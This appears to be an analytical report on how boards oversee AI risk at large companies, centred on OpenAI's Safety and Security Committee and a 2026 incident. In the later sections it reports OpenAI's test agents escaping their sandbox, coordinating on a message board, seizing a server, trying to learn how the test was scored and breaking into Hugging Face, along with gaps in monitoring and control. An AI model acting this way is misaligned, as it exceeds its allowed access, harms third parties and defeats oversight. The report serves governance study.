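Microsoft has split AI oversight between committees. By 2024 its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversaw responsible AI, the company's term for its policies on matters such as fairness, safety and acceptable use. The audit committee oversaw cybersecurity as well as the accounts.

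A model that is very good at hacking would test this division. The audit committee would naturally think about attacks on Microsoft, and the policy committee about whether customers were misusing the model. If the model could help outsiders break into Microsoft's systems, which many other companies and governments depend on, someone would have to connect the two concerns. The two chairs or the full board could easily do this, but only if they recognised that both committees were looking at the same problem.

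Alphabet, Google's parent company, has relied more on one committee. In 2024 its Audit and Compliance Committee covered financial reporting, data security, legal compliance and several other kinds of risk. When one committee covers so much, a risk is less likely to be left without a committee responsible for it. The drawback is that the committee can have too much work, as Walker saw at British banks, where audit committees already had more than enough to do.

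Meta assigns AI oversight to its Privacy and Product Compliance Committee and has a separate committee for audit and risk oversight. According to the 2025 proxy statement that Wenger quotes, the privacy committee oversees product compliance, including content, the well-being of young people, and "artificial intelligence development and implementation". The word "development" could cover a model long before the public can use it. The description doesn't mention catastrophic risk, the decision to release a model, or internal deployment (a developer's use of a model inside the company, including in testing and research).

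All of this comes under the heading of product compliance, which may narrow what the committee asks. A model that only Meta's researchers use is not obviously a product, and few rules may apply to it. Blue Bell's directors learned that following food regulations was not the same as overseeing food safety. A committee that asked only whether Meta's models complied with the law could make the same mistake. The description also does not give the committee the power to stop a release, a power that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has.

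### From a safety council to the board

AI companies often have internal groups whose names sound like board committees. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's main AI laboratory, has a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research and products against Google's principles for AI. It also has an AGI Safety Council, led by its co-founder Shane Legg, which deals with extreme risks from more advanced systems. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can do.) Executives and staff run these councils, which are not committees of Alphabet's board.

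Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company draws up a response plan when early-warning tests indicate that a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability. One or more of the two councils and a similar body at Google then review and approve the plan. Microsoft's framework from the same month left the decision to deploy such a model to executive officers or people they chose, and Meta's left it to senior leaders. Under all three frameworks, managers could complete the whole procedure before any board director heard about the model.

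A tester's finding has to be reported twice to reach a director. The tester first reports it to the council or executives, and someone there then has to tell a board committee. The frameworks mostly deal with the first report. Outsiders know much less about the second, at AI developers and elsewhere. In EY's review of Fortune 100 filings, only 16% of companies described how managers report to directors on AI, and 8% named a manager who does.

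| What companies disclosed in 2025 | AI | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| How managers report to the board or a committee | 16% | 100% |
| At least one manager who reports | 8% | 89% |
| How often managers report | 9% | 99% |

An investor can therefore usually find out who briefs a large company's directors on cybersecurity, but seldom who briefs them on AI. An SEC advisory committee has recommended that companies disclose how their boards oversee the use of AI, Wenger reports. Judging by what happened with cybersecurity, a requirement would probably lead many of these companies to disclose who briefs directors on AI within a few years. It wouldn't guarantee that directors received good reports, as Wells Fargo's 230 dismissals showed.

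Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, describes its AI oversight more clearly than most companies. Its November 2025 proxy statement, quoted in Equilar's *Tracking AI Disclosures*, lists four levels: the board and its audit and risk committee, an AI governance committee, a responsible AI team, and employees. From its name alone, a reader could easily mistake the AI governance committee for a group of directors. The waste company Republic Services has a similar structure, with a board, an Investment Steering Committee and an AI Governance Team, according to Equilar's *Tracking AI Disclosures Across Corporate America*.

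### Shareholders ask for a charter

Shareholders can ask a company to clarify its AI oversight by putting a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. In 2024 Trillium, an investment firm, proposed that Alphabet amend the charter of its Audit and Compliance Committee to make it explicitly responsible for overseeing AI. Alphabet's board opposed the change, arguing that directors already oversaw AI, and the proposal failed.

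Alphabet's reply may well have been accurate. But if directors were already doing the work, it would have been easy to add a sentence to the charter, and everyone would then have known which directors to hold responsible. The best argument against adding it is probably one that Lipton and colleagues make about charters in general, that plaintiffs can cite a written duty when a committee falls short of it. A board can reasonably worry about that, but outsiders want the duty in writing largely so that they can hold the committee to it.

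Wenger reports that 49% of American investors in Glass Lewis's 2024 survey said a committee charter or similar document should set out the board's oversight of AI. These investors would not necessarily all vote for a particular proposal. Nine shareholder proposals in 2025 dealt explicitly with companies' use of AI, the same number as in 2024, but many were for something other than written board oversight. Shareholders at Meta, for instance, requested reports on subjects such as the use of data for AI and the role of deepfakes in child exploitation.

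Several proposals at Meta won high support from independent shareholders, but the overall results didn't show this because the company has two classes of shares. One class carries far more votes per share, and Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, holds most of it. If a founder with 60% of the votes opposes a proposal and the other shareholders split evenly, the proposal gets 20%, which looks like a heavy defeat even though half of the outside votes were in favor.

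Shareholders are also voting on fewer proposals. Henderson and Smith count about 300 at S&P 500 companies in the 2026 season, 43% fewer than in 2024. Companies used to ask the SEC's staff to confirm that they could leave a proposal off the ballot, but in November 2025 the staff largely stopped answering. Companies now decide for themselves and risk a lawsuit if they exclude one. Environmental and social proposals, which have included many of those on AI, averaged 15% support.

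Investors could instead vote against the directors responsible for AI, but they rarely do. The chairs of audit, risk and technology committees averaged 97% support in 2026, compared with 92% for the chairs of nominating and governance committees. Microsoft gives each share one vote, so its outside shareholders could in principle vote these directors out. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, as Larry Page and Sergey Brin together do at Alphabet, so they can choose the directors who write the committee charters.

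## OpenAI's division of oversight between two boards

Since October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has controlled OpenAI Group PBC, the business that builds and sells the models. The two have separate boards. The foundation chooses the business's directors, as Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta because he holds most of the votes. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees safety at both organizations and can halt the release of a model, whereas Boeing's safety committee can only make recommendations. How effective this power is depends on what information the SSC receives and who decides whether a question is about safety.

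The business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, the foundation held a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, when the deal closed. The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares that carries the sole right to appoint its directors. It can also remove them, although Not For Private Gain points out that this right isn't exclusive.

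OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed for changes, and both agreed not to object in return for commitments. The commitments to California are in a memorandum of understanding dated October 27, 2025, and those to Delaware are much the same. Even the campaign's lawyers, who think the public lost out overall, call the result a substantial improvement on the first plan.

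### From advising the board to halting releases

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Six months after that, OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Six of its nine original members, Altman and five employees who led research, security and safety teams, worked for the company whose safety they were reviewing. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

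The Safety and Security Committee's first job was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes the new arrangement that followed, which left out Altman and the other employees.

| Date | Members | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Bret Taylor (chair), two other outside directors, Altman and five employees | Recommends to the full board |
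| September 2024 | Zico Kolter (chair) and three other outside directors | Can delay a release, along with the full board |
| October 2025 | Kolter stays as chair and may not join the company's board | Has an approval right by contract and can halt a release |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins | No announced change |

Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Putting an outsider in charge removed a conflict of interest, since a chief executive who wants to launch a model shouldn't review the launch. The change also took the heads of security and preparedness off the committee. Adams and colleagues' work on boards suggests that this is a drawback, because executives who attend only by invitation may share less. OpenAI said that company leaders would brief the SSC on the safety tests for major releases and that the committee would have regular contact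 with the safety and security teams, which is probably the more valuable promise.

The 2025 agreements also make the SSC's authority harder to weaken quietly. OpenAI's foundation must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to that authority, whereas Boeing's board could change its safety committee's main task from "direct oversight" to "review and recommend" without asking anyone.

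### Who holds what

The memorandum divides the work among committees of both boards.

| Committee | Board | What the memorandum provides |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security | Foundation | Approval right over the company's safety and security actions; can require safeguards or halt releases |
| Mission & Strategy | Foundation | Members available to meet the attorney general twice a year |
| Audit & Risk | Company | Independent directors only; duties unspecified |
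| Compensation | Company | Independent directors only; duties unspecified |
| Nominating & Governance | Company | Independent directors only; duties unspecified |

The SSC can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when a model meets the company's own thresholds. Its chair, Kolter, may attend all meetings of the company's board and committees as an observer. He also receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, and any additional information they get about safety and security. He can therefore observe Audit & Risk Committee meetings and notice when its work overlaps with the SSC's. This is a good way to prevent gaps between the two committees' responsibilities, though it relies heavily on one part-time director having time to attend.

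Such overlaps are likely. If a model broke into a customer's systems during a test, the Audit & Risk Committee would naturally take up the cost, insurance and disclosures, while the SSC would ask whether testing should continue. The Compensation Committee could affect safety without discussing it, by tying executives' bonuses to launch dates, much as Silicon Valley Bank tied pay to short-term earnings. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not publicly confirmed the existence or membership of the company's three committees.

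Under the memorandum, members of the Mission & Strategy Committee are to be available to the attorney general twice a year and senior people from the company every quarter, but, somewhat oddly, it sets no meetings with the SSC. Some directors may belong to both committees, and the attorney general can presumably ask to meet Kolter. Still, the attorney general is the official best placed to enforce the SSC's powers and has no guarantee of hearing from its members.

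### What paragraph 8 does

Paragraph 8 of the memorandum commits the company to a rule in its certificate of incorporation. On "safety and security issues", directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The rule also covers decisions by members of the SSC.

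This rule departs sharply from ordinary company law. The invented company's board would have rejected a worthwhile safeguard because it counted only the company's losses. Under paragraph 8, the directors would have had to consider what the accident would do to humanity, and the safeguard would have looked cheap by comparison. The rule closes that coverage gap for every issue it applies to.

On all other issues, the company's directors go back to balancing stockholders' interests against others. Suppose engineers want to delay a model by a month to strengthen the software that confines it, and the delay would cost $300 million in sales. If the company treats this as a safety issue, the SSC has a right of approval, and the directors can't count the $300 million as a loss to stockholders. If the company treats it as a scheduling issue, the directors may weigh the lost sales against the benefits,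 and the SSC may never hear of it. The model is equally dangerous in both cases, but the classification determines who oversees the decision and whose interests count.

Money can still influence safety decisions when the rule applies. A director could argue that sales pay for research that benefits humanity, or that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals. Both arguments are based on the mission, and both favor releasing the model. But OpenAI's charter, which the company must publish and follow, commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help that project instead. Not For Private Gain calls for the company to explain how it would do this.

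Paragraph 8 also names only directors and members of the SSC. Executives make most safety decisions, including whether to tell a director about something. Altman is a director, so the rule binds him when he acts as one, but a manager who approves a release on his behalf may not be a director.

### What counts as safety and security

Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had not publicly explained what "safety and security" covers. The SSC gets its approval right from a contract between the foundation and the company, which should contain the details. OpenAI must show the contract to the attorney general but hasn't published it.

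The memorandum quotes a September 2024 decision by the nonprofit's board that put the SSC in charge of overseeing safety practices in "model development and deployment", so the committee's oversight starts well before a release. But the power to halt that the memorandum spells out covers only the release of models and AI systems. The unpublished contract probably determines whether the SSC can also stop a training run or internal deployment. That power matters because a model can do damage before any customer uses it, as OpenAI's own models did when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

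Several recent decisions could fall under either board's oversight. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that the company's new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. An executive could fairly describe halving that overhead as a cost saving. A new design may make a model cheaper to run but its reasoning harder to monitor, and researchers may choose the design long before anyone reviews the finished model. Not For Private Gain also asked whether the SSC had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which is both a sale and a decision about how a customer will use the models.

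No definition could settle all such cases in advance, and OpenAI may have good reasons to keep some of the contract private. Knowing who decides the doubtful cases would help a lot. If managers do, they can keep an issue from the SSC without breaking any rule, perhaps without realizing they have done so. The SSC could avoid this by deciding for itself what falls within its remit, much as Walker wanted bank committees to err towards overlap.

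### The chief executive decides first

Most decisions about releasing a model start with managers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the procedure for models that might help cause "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

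Staff first test the model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group judges whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of ability. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger and must have safeguards before release. One at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger and must have safeguards even during development. Staff then report on how well the safeguards work, and the group recommends releasing the model, testing it further or adding safeguards.

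The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. He also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, and can decide without the group's participation. The SSC has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision.

The Safety Advisory Group is weak compared with an American bank's chief risk officer, who reports directly to a board committee as well as to the chief executive. The group sends its recommendations to the chief executive, and the framework entitles the SSC to reports from him but not directly from the group. A careful SSC can ask for the group's original advice, but it has to know when to ask.

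The framework also describes a weaker SSC than the memorandum does. Under the framework, the SSC reviews decisions, so it has to notice a bad one and object, whereas the approval right in the memorandum lets it hold up a release by doing nothing. But the memorandum describes that right as consistent with OpenAI's practice before the restructuring, so the SSC may have had more power than the framework's wording suggests.

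### A second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published another document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident |
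| Dangers | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Internal use | Covers major new AI agents, and Critical models during development | Covers some cases, where a model might get around oversight |
| Outside testers | OpenAI "will work with" them when it judges deeper testing necessary and feasible | OpenAI "may solicit" outside input |
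| Named overseer | SSC | OpenAI Ireland's board for the EU; SSC sees material updates |

Not For Private Gain calls the new framework watered-down, which is fair for its treatment of internal use and outside testing. The new framework also drops the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop developing a Critical model until OpenAI has worked out suitable safeguards. The critics worry that OpenAI faces penalties for breaking the weaker document but not the stronger one. But the new framework is broader in some ways. A model that helped to kill 60 people would meet its definition of severe harm but fall far short of the Preparedness Framework's. The new framework also covers manipulation, after OpenAI moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework in 2025, though OpenAI calls its approach to this danger exploratory. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its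 approach.

The second framework adds a third board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that supplies the models in the EU. Its directors oversee the most serious risks there. They and the SSC could both be responsible for the same model, built in California by people who answer to neither. This duplication is useful if the Irish directors ask their own questions, but it becomes a boundary gap if each board assumes that the other has checked the model. The new framework refers readers to the old one for the details of how OpenAI approves a release.

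In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to review the document at least once a year and said it expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. In early September 2026, the April 2025 version was still in force, and it didn't mention the two boards. By then OpenAI had already identified its first Critical model, Astra, which could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems. In August, OpenAI paused some training and said it would revise the framework. On September 1, it judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model's safeguards were good enough for release under the existing framework.

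Delaying Astra to improve its safeguards was the right kind of response. But OpenAI was setting the standard for a Critical model while deciding whether Astra met it. Updating the framework earlier could have prevented this. Neither announcement mentions the SSC. It may well have approved the safeguards, but the public cannot tell. OpenAI returned to the subject in November with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which deals separately with research, internal deployment and public release.

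### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that many other times, a model had been delayed while the committee waited for information it had requested before its final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

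He was describing his own committee's work, in a case about whether OpenAI had kept to its mission, so he had reason to present it well. But he was under oath, and the claim is specific enough that it would be embarrassing if false. His testimony also provides more than the public record contains for Boeing's safety committee or Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee. The informal delays are at least as encouraging as the formal ones, because Walker wanted banks to hold back any product that left their directors undecided, and the SSC seems to be doing this in practice.

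The testimony leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why, so a delay could have been two days to finish a report or two months to fix a dangerous flaw. The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up much. A better test of its authority would be whether managers accepted a long delay to an important model when a competitor was about to release one.

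A public report could answer some of these questions. The company must publish one on its progress toward its mission at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. It had not appeared by early September, when Not For Private Gain asked that it cover the SSC's interventions, staff and budget.

### Part-time directors and shared seats

The same critics found no public evidence that the foundation had anyone working full time on overseeing the company. It had made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and it still had no chief executive. The SSC's members are part-time directors, though they may have help that OpenAI hasn't announced. The foundation could get help from the company, which the memorandum obliges to provide staff and access to its technology free of charge. If the two disagree about what the foundation reasonably needs,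 the foundation's board decides.

Testimony at the trial from Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave the critics another reason to worry. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor said the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organization. His description leaves out the SSC, through which the foundation has most of its say over safety, though this may mean little because the question was about research.

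In early September 2026 the foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain counted six with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including the heads of two large customers, Nubank and BNY, who had joined both boards in July. Stokel-Walker (2026) interviewed Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, for *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* She thinks the agreements offer stronger protections than earlier proposals, but she said of directors with seats on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

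One advantage of shared directors is that the foundation learns what the company's board knows without anyone having to report it. Paragraph 8 also gives these directors the same duty in both roles on safety issues. But sharing directors makes it harder for the foundation to correct the company. Its strongest sanction is to replace the company's directors, and nearly everyone voting on that would be judging a board they sit on. Directors with two seats must take yearly training on their duties, some of it from the company's own chief compliance officer, but the training seems unlikely to make much difference.

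### Paul Christiano joins the committee

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and advises the US government's center for testing AI. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Days before his appointment, the critics complained that OpenAI had not yet named a second director who would serve only the foundation, which it had promised to do within a year. By their count, two of eleven directors now serve only the foundation.

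Christiano's concern about AI risk is probably the best thing about his appointment. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gave subjective estimates of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control of AI: 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by behavior and results they can verify. The SSC now has at least two members who can question a safety test in detail, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee had few who could have questioned the bank's models of interest rates.

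One more expert doesn't give the committee a staff, and it still depends on employees being willing to speak. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety and alignment. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied wrongdoing and warned that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. This is only their side of a dispute, but if they are right about the fear, the SSC will hear less from employees, whatever its formal powers. They sent the letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and a "Mission Advisory Council", and told all three bodies that they were responsible for overseeing safety.

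Outside testers could give the SSC another source of information. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, would start evaluating its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. If the testers can take a worrying result straight to Kolter and Christiano, they could do much of the work of a permanent staff. If their results go to managers first, the committee will rely on the people it oversees to pass them on.

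## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's chain of oversight

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since late May, but OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone told the foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The SSC is best known for its power to stop releases, but these agents were still in testing, and OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. The break-in therefore tests whether OpenAI's oversight covers models before anyone proposes to release them.

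The agents were AI models that used software tools to work on tasks on their own. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the test in an environment that was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

### Warnings from May to July

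OpenAI published most of the dates in a technical report on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in a training run left a note for other agents, which grew into a message board | |
| Late May | Agents got onto the internet without permission | "An internal team" noticed this and some of the messages |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert | On-call responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that stopping the test was not required |
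| July 4–5 | The agents' activity brought down an internal server | Security staff opened an incident and found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the server's software |
| July 7 | | OpenAI restarted the tests after making repairs |
| July 8 | Agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
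| July 19–20 | Another security alert | Responders stopped the test and linked OpenAI's agents to the attack |
| July 21 | | OpenAI told the public |

The July 17 entry shows that, four days after the attack ended, OpenAI still thought it might be one of the victims.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best source on the scale of the attack. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher wrote it after six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That is far below the threshold for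 severe harm in either of OpenAI's safety frameworks, although OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

### Who could have stopped the test

In late May, the researchers running the training were probably in the best position to act. The Safety Advisory Group also had reason to be interested, because a model getting around its confinement is evidence of what it can do. OpenAI hasn't said which team noticed the problem or whom that team told.

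On June 27 the question reached security staff. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the on-call staff determined that the test could continue, while OpenAI's own report uses the word "advised". If they only gave advice, someone else made the decision, and OpenAI hasn't said who. The advice is easier to understand given the responders' usual job, which is to find out whether an intruder has got in. They had traced the alert to the company's own hacking test, in which agents are supposed to attack things. Whether the agents were still respecting the test's limits was more a question for safety researchers.

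The restart on July 7 is harder to defend. By then OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of part of its own systems. On-call responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders handling the incident either didn't know about it or didn't grasp its significance. Security staff blocked the route the agents had used and removed their access, as expected. Somebody also needed to ask why the agents kept doing this, and whether to run them again before finding out. Within about a day of the restart, the agents were back on the internet.

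In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promised clearer rules about which teams must respond to a warning and "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", which suggests that the old rules were unclear. OpenAI also explained that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which describes a boundary gap, in this case among staff.

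Several other people and groups could have made these decisions.

| Who | Why the decision could have been theirs | Role before July 19 that OpenAI has described |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | They ran the training and the tests | Noticed the problem in May, if the "internal team" was theirs |
| Security staff | They handled the alerts | Investigated twice, advised against stopping in June, made repairs in July |
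| Safety Advisory Group | It assesses models' abilities and safeguards | None |
| Chief executive | He can accept or refuse risk under the Preparedness Framework | None |
| The company's Audit & Risk Committee | An attack on another company brings liability and other losses | None |
| The foundation's SSC | It oversees safety in development as well as deployment | None |

The blanks in the last column don't prove that nobody told these people, because OpenAI wrote the report mainly about technical lessons and said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. But staff well below either board took every action OpenAI has described from those weeks.

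### What the SSC was told

OpenAI has said more about the SSC's role after the attack. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing the committee on new restrictions in its research systems. Three days later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI then said it would take the completed review to the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group. In its August report, it wrote that the investigation and repairs had gone through its usual safety governance, but it did not say what either body had asked for or changed.

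All of this concerns the response to the break-in. Not For Private Gain wrote in September that it did not know whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier failures, and it asked OpenAI to disclose whether anyone had in the company's first annual report on its mission.

METR's investigation could not have answered the question. OpenAI set its scope, which left out the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and the planned repairs. Nearly all the records the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. The investigators were unusually frank about the pressures on them, and wrote that they had kept in mind the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in. They stood by their conclusions, and their account of the agents' behaviour seems trustworthy. But no independent investigator has published an account of who at OpenAI knew what, and OpenAI wrote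 its own account with lawyers involved and when litigation was likely.

If the SSC heard about the message board in June and let the tests continue, it misjudged the danger or lacked the power to act. If it heard nothing, it lacked information, as Boeing's directors did when warnings from the factory didn't reach them. The second seems more likely, because even the leaders of the July response didn't have all the information, and a committee of part-time directors would normally learn of such things from people like them.

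Regular committee meetings wouldn't have helped much either. Agents first got onto the internet through OpenAI's internal server on May 26, 46 days before the break-in began. A committee that met quarterly, the minimum for the risk committees of large American banks, would have had about a 50% chance of meeting in that time, and about a 15% chance of meeting between the June 27 alert and the break-in. The SSC may meet more often, but oversight of testing has to depend mostly on someone calling the chair between meetings.

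### Does the SSC oversee testing?

On paper, the committee's remit covers the test, because it includes model development, and testing is part of development. OpenAI's conduct after the attack suggests the same. It briefed the committee on restrictions in its research systems and gave it oversight of an inquiry into a model that no customer would ever use. It would be odd for the committee to oversee the inquiry into a test but not the test itself, so this doesn't look like a gap in coverage.

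In practice, a release comes to the committee's attention because it has a planned date, a file of test results and a final review, and because managers need the committee's consent to launch. Kolter's testimony about delays described that kind of work. A test has none of these features. OpenAI says only a small number of its staff used the research model behind most of the attack. A committee that looked only at models up for release would never have come across it.

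OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a related weakness. It requires safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, but staff find out whether a model is that dangerous largely by testing it, and they switch safeguards off to get an accurate result. The riskiest moment can therefore come before the Safety Advisory Group has any result to assess. OpenAI already used monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and these covered most of its staff's use of coding agents, but they did not run on the tests that led to the attack.

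No board committee could approve each of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI started in this set of experiments alone. Tests of hacking ability are also a safety measure, and if every test needed the SSC's consent, staff might run fewer of them and know less about their models. The committee could instead approve general conditions, such as how well OpenAI must isolate its strongest models before testing them without safeguards, and list the events that staff must report to its chair within a day. Any sensible list would surely include an agent taking administrator-level control of a company system. The SSC may already have set such conditions, but if so, they didn't prevent the restart.

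It's less clear that the SSC could have ordered a halt, because its only publicly known power to halt covers releases. If the committee had learned of the problem on July 6 and objected to the restart, managers would probably have listened, but people outside OpenAI can't tell whether they would have been required to.

Government rules had a similar gap. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that California's law on advanced AI didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. The EU's reporting rules may not cover the research model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In August, OpenAI asked for a broader law that would require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, Fortune (2026) reported.

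### New alarms and a rule for stopping

On July 25 OpenAI stopped all work with the research model and models derived from it. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that on August 7 it paused work on Astra until it could meet stricter security requirements. It also held back its largest planned training run. These pauses delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money, and they are the strongest sign that it took the incident seriously. OpenAI hasn't said whether the SSC required any of them. Not For Private Gain reports that the large training run restarted on August 28, two days after OpenAI published its findings. This restart was much bigger than the one in July, and the public doesn't know who approved it either.

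OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever the model uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The rule covers models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack. The monitoring is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't.

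Under the new rule, responders would need a good reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they let it run because they saw no need to stop it. The rule works like Walker's rule for banks, except that it applies to staff on duty, who, unlike any committee of directors, can act within the hour.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation, with hindsight about this incident. People at OpenAI had noticed the message board in both May and June, so detection wasn't the main problem, and the rule about pausing probably matters more than the extra alerts. The published plan lists the kinds of staff who must respond but doesn't set a severity level at which they must tell the SSC.

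### The preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assesses whether models could cause a catastrophe. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among existing teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, summarised the report and later added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* didn't withdraw its report.

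Both accounts have different people responsible for different dangers, and they differ mostly over whether those people still make up a team. The three subjects match the categories in the Preparedness Framework, but the Hugging Face attack doesn't fit neatly into any of them. It was a cyberattack, but it was alarming because hundreds of agents worked together against the limits of their task. A cybersecurity specialist might study the break-in and leave the agents' cooperation to someone else. The arrangement could work well if Jain has the time and authority to look at such cases as a whole. OpenAI didn't publicly name the executive in charge of this work until it answered the newspaper.

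### The dismissed employees' letter

In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact at the company, and Mikita Balesni had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. The three published their open letter on October 8.

OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. It described a pattern of violations but gave no details, and it didn't link the dismissals to METR or the incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. Wang said she was told the reason was her access to an executive's email. She said she had been given the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department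 to remove it.

Outsiders can't judge who is right. A company that has just suffered a serious security failure has reason to be strict about information, and employees can be sincere about safety and still break rules. But Korbak and colleagues also write that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along and that staff no longer know what is allowed, a point that doesn't depend on the merits of their own cases. Employees who aren't sure what they may tell an outside investigator could become just as cautious about approaching a director.

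The letter also hints that staff could reach directors. According to the letter, Balesni had discussed his work on keeping models' reasoning readable with board members and senior executives. If staff could talk to directors about research policy, they could presumably have told them about a message board, provided they had understood what it meant.

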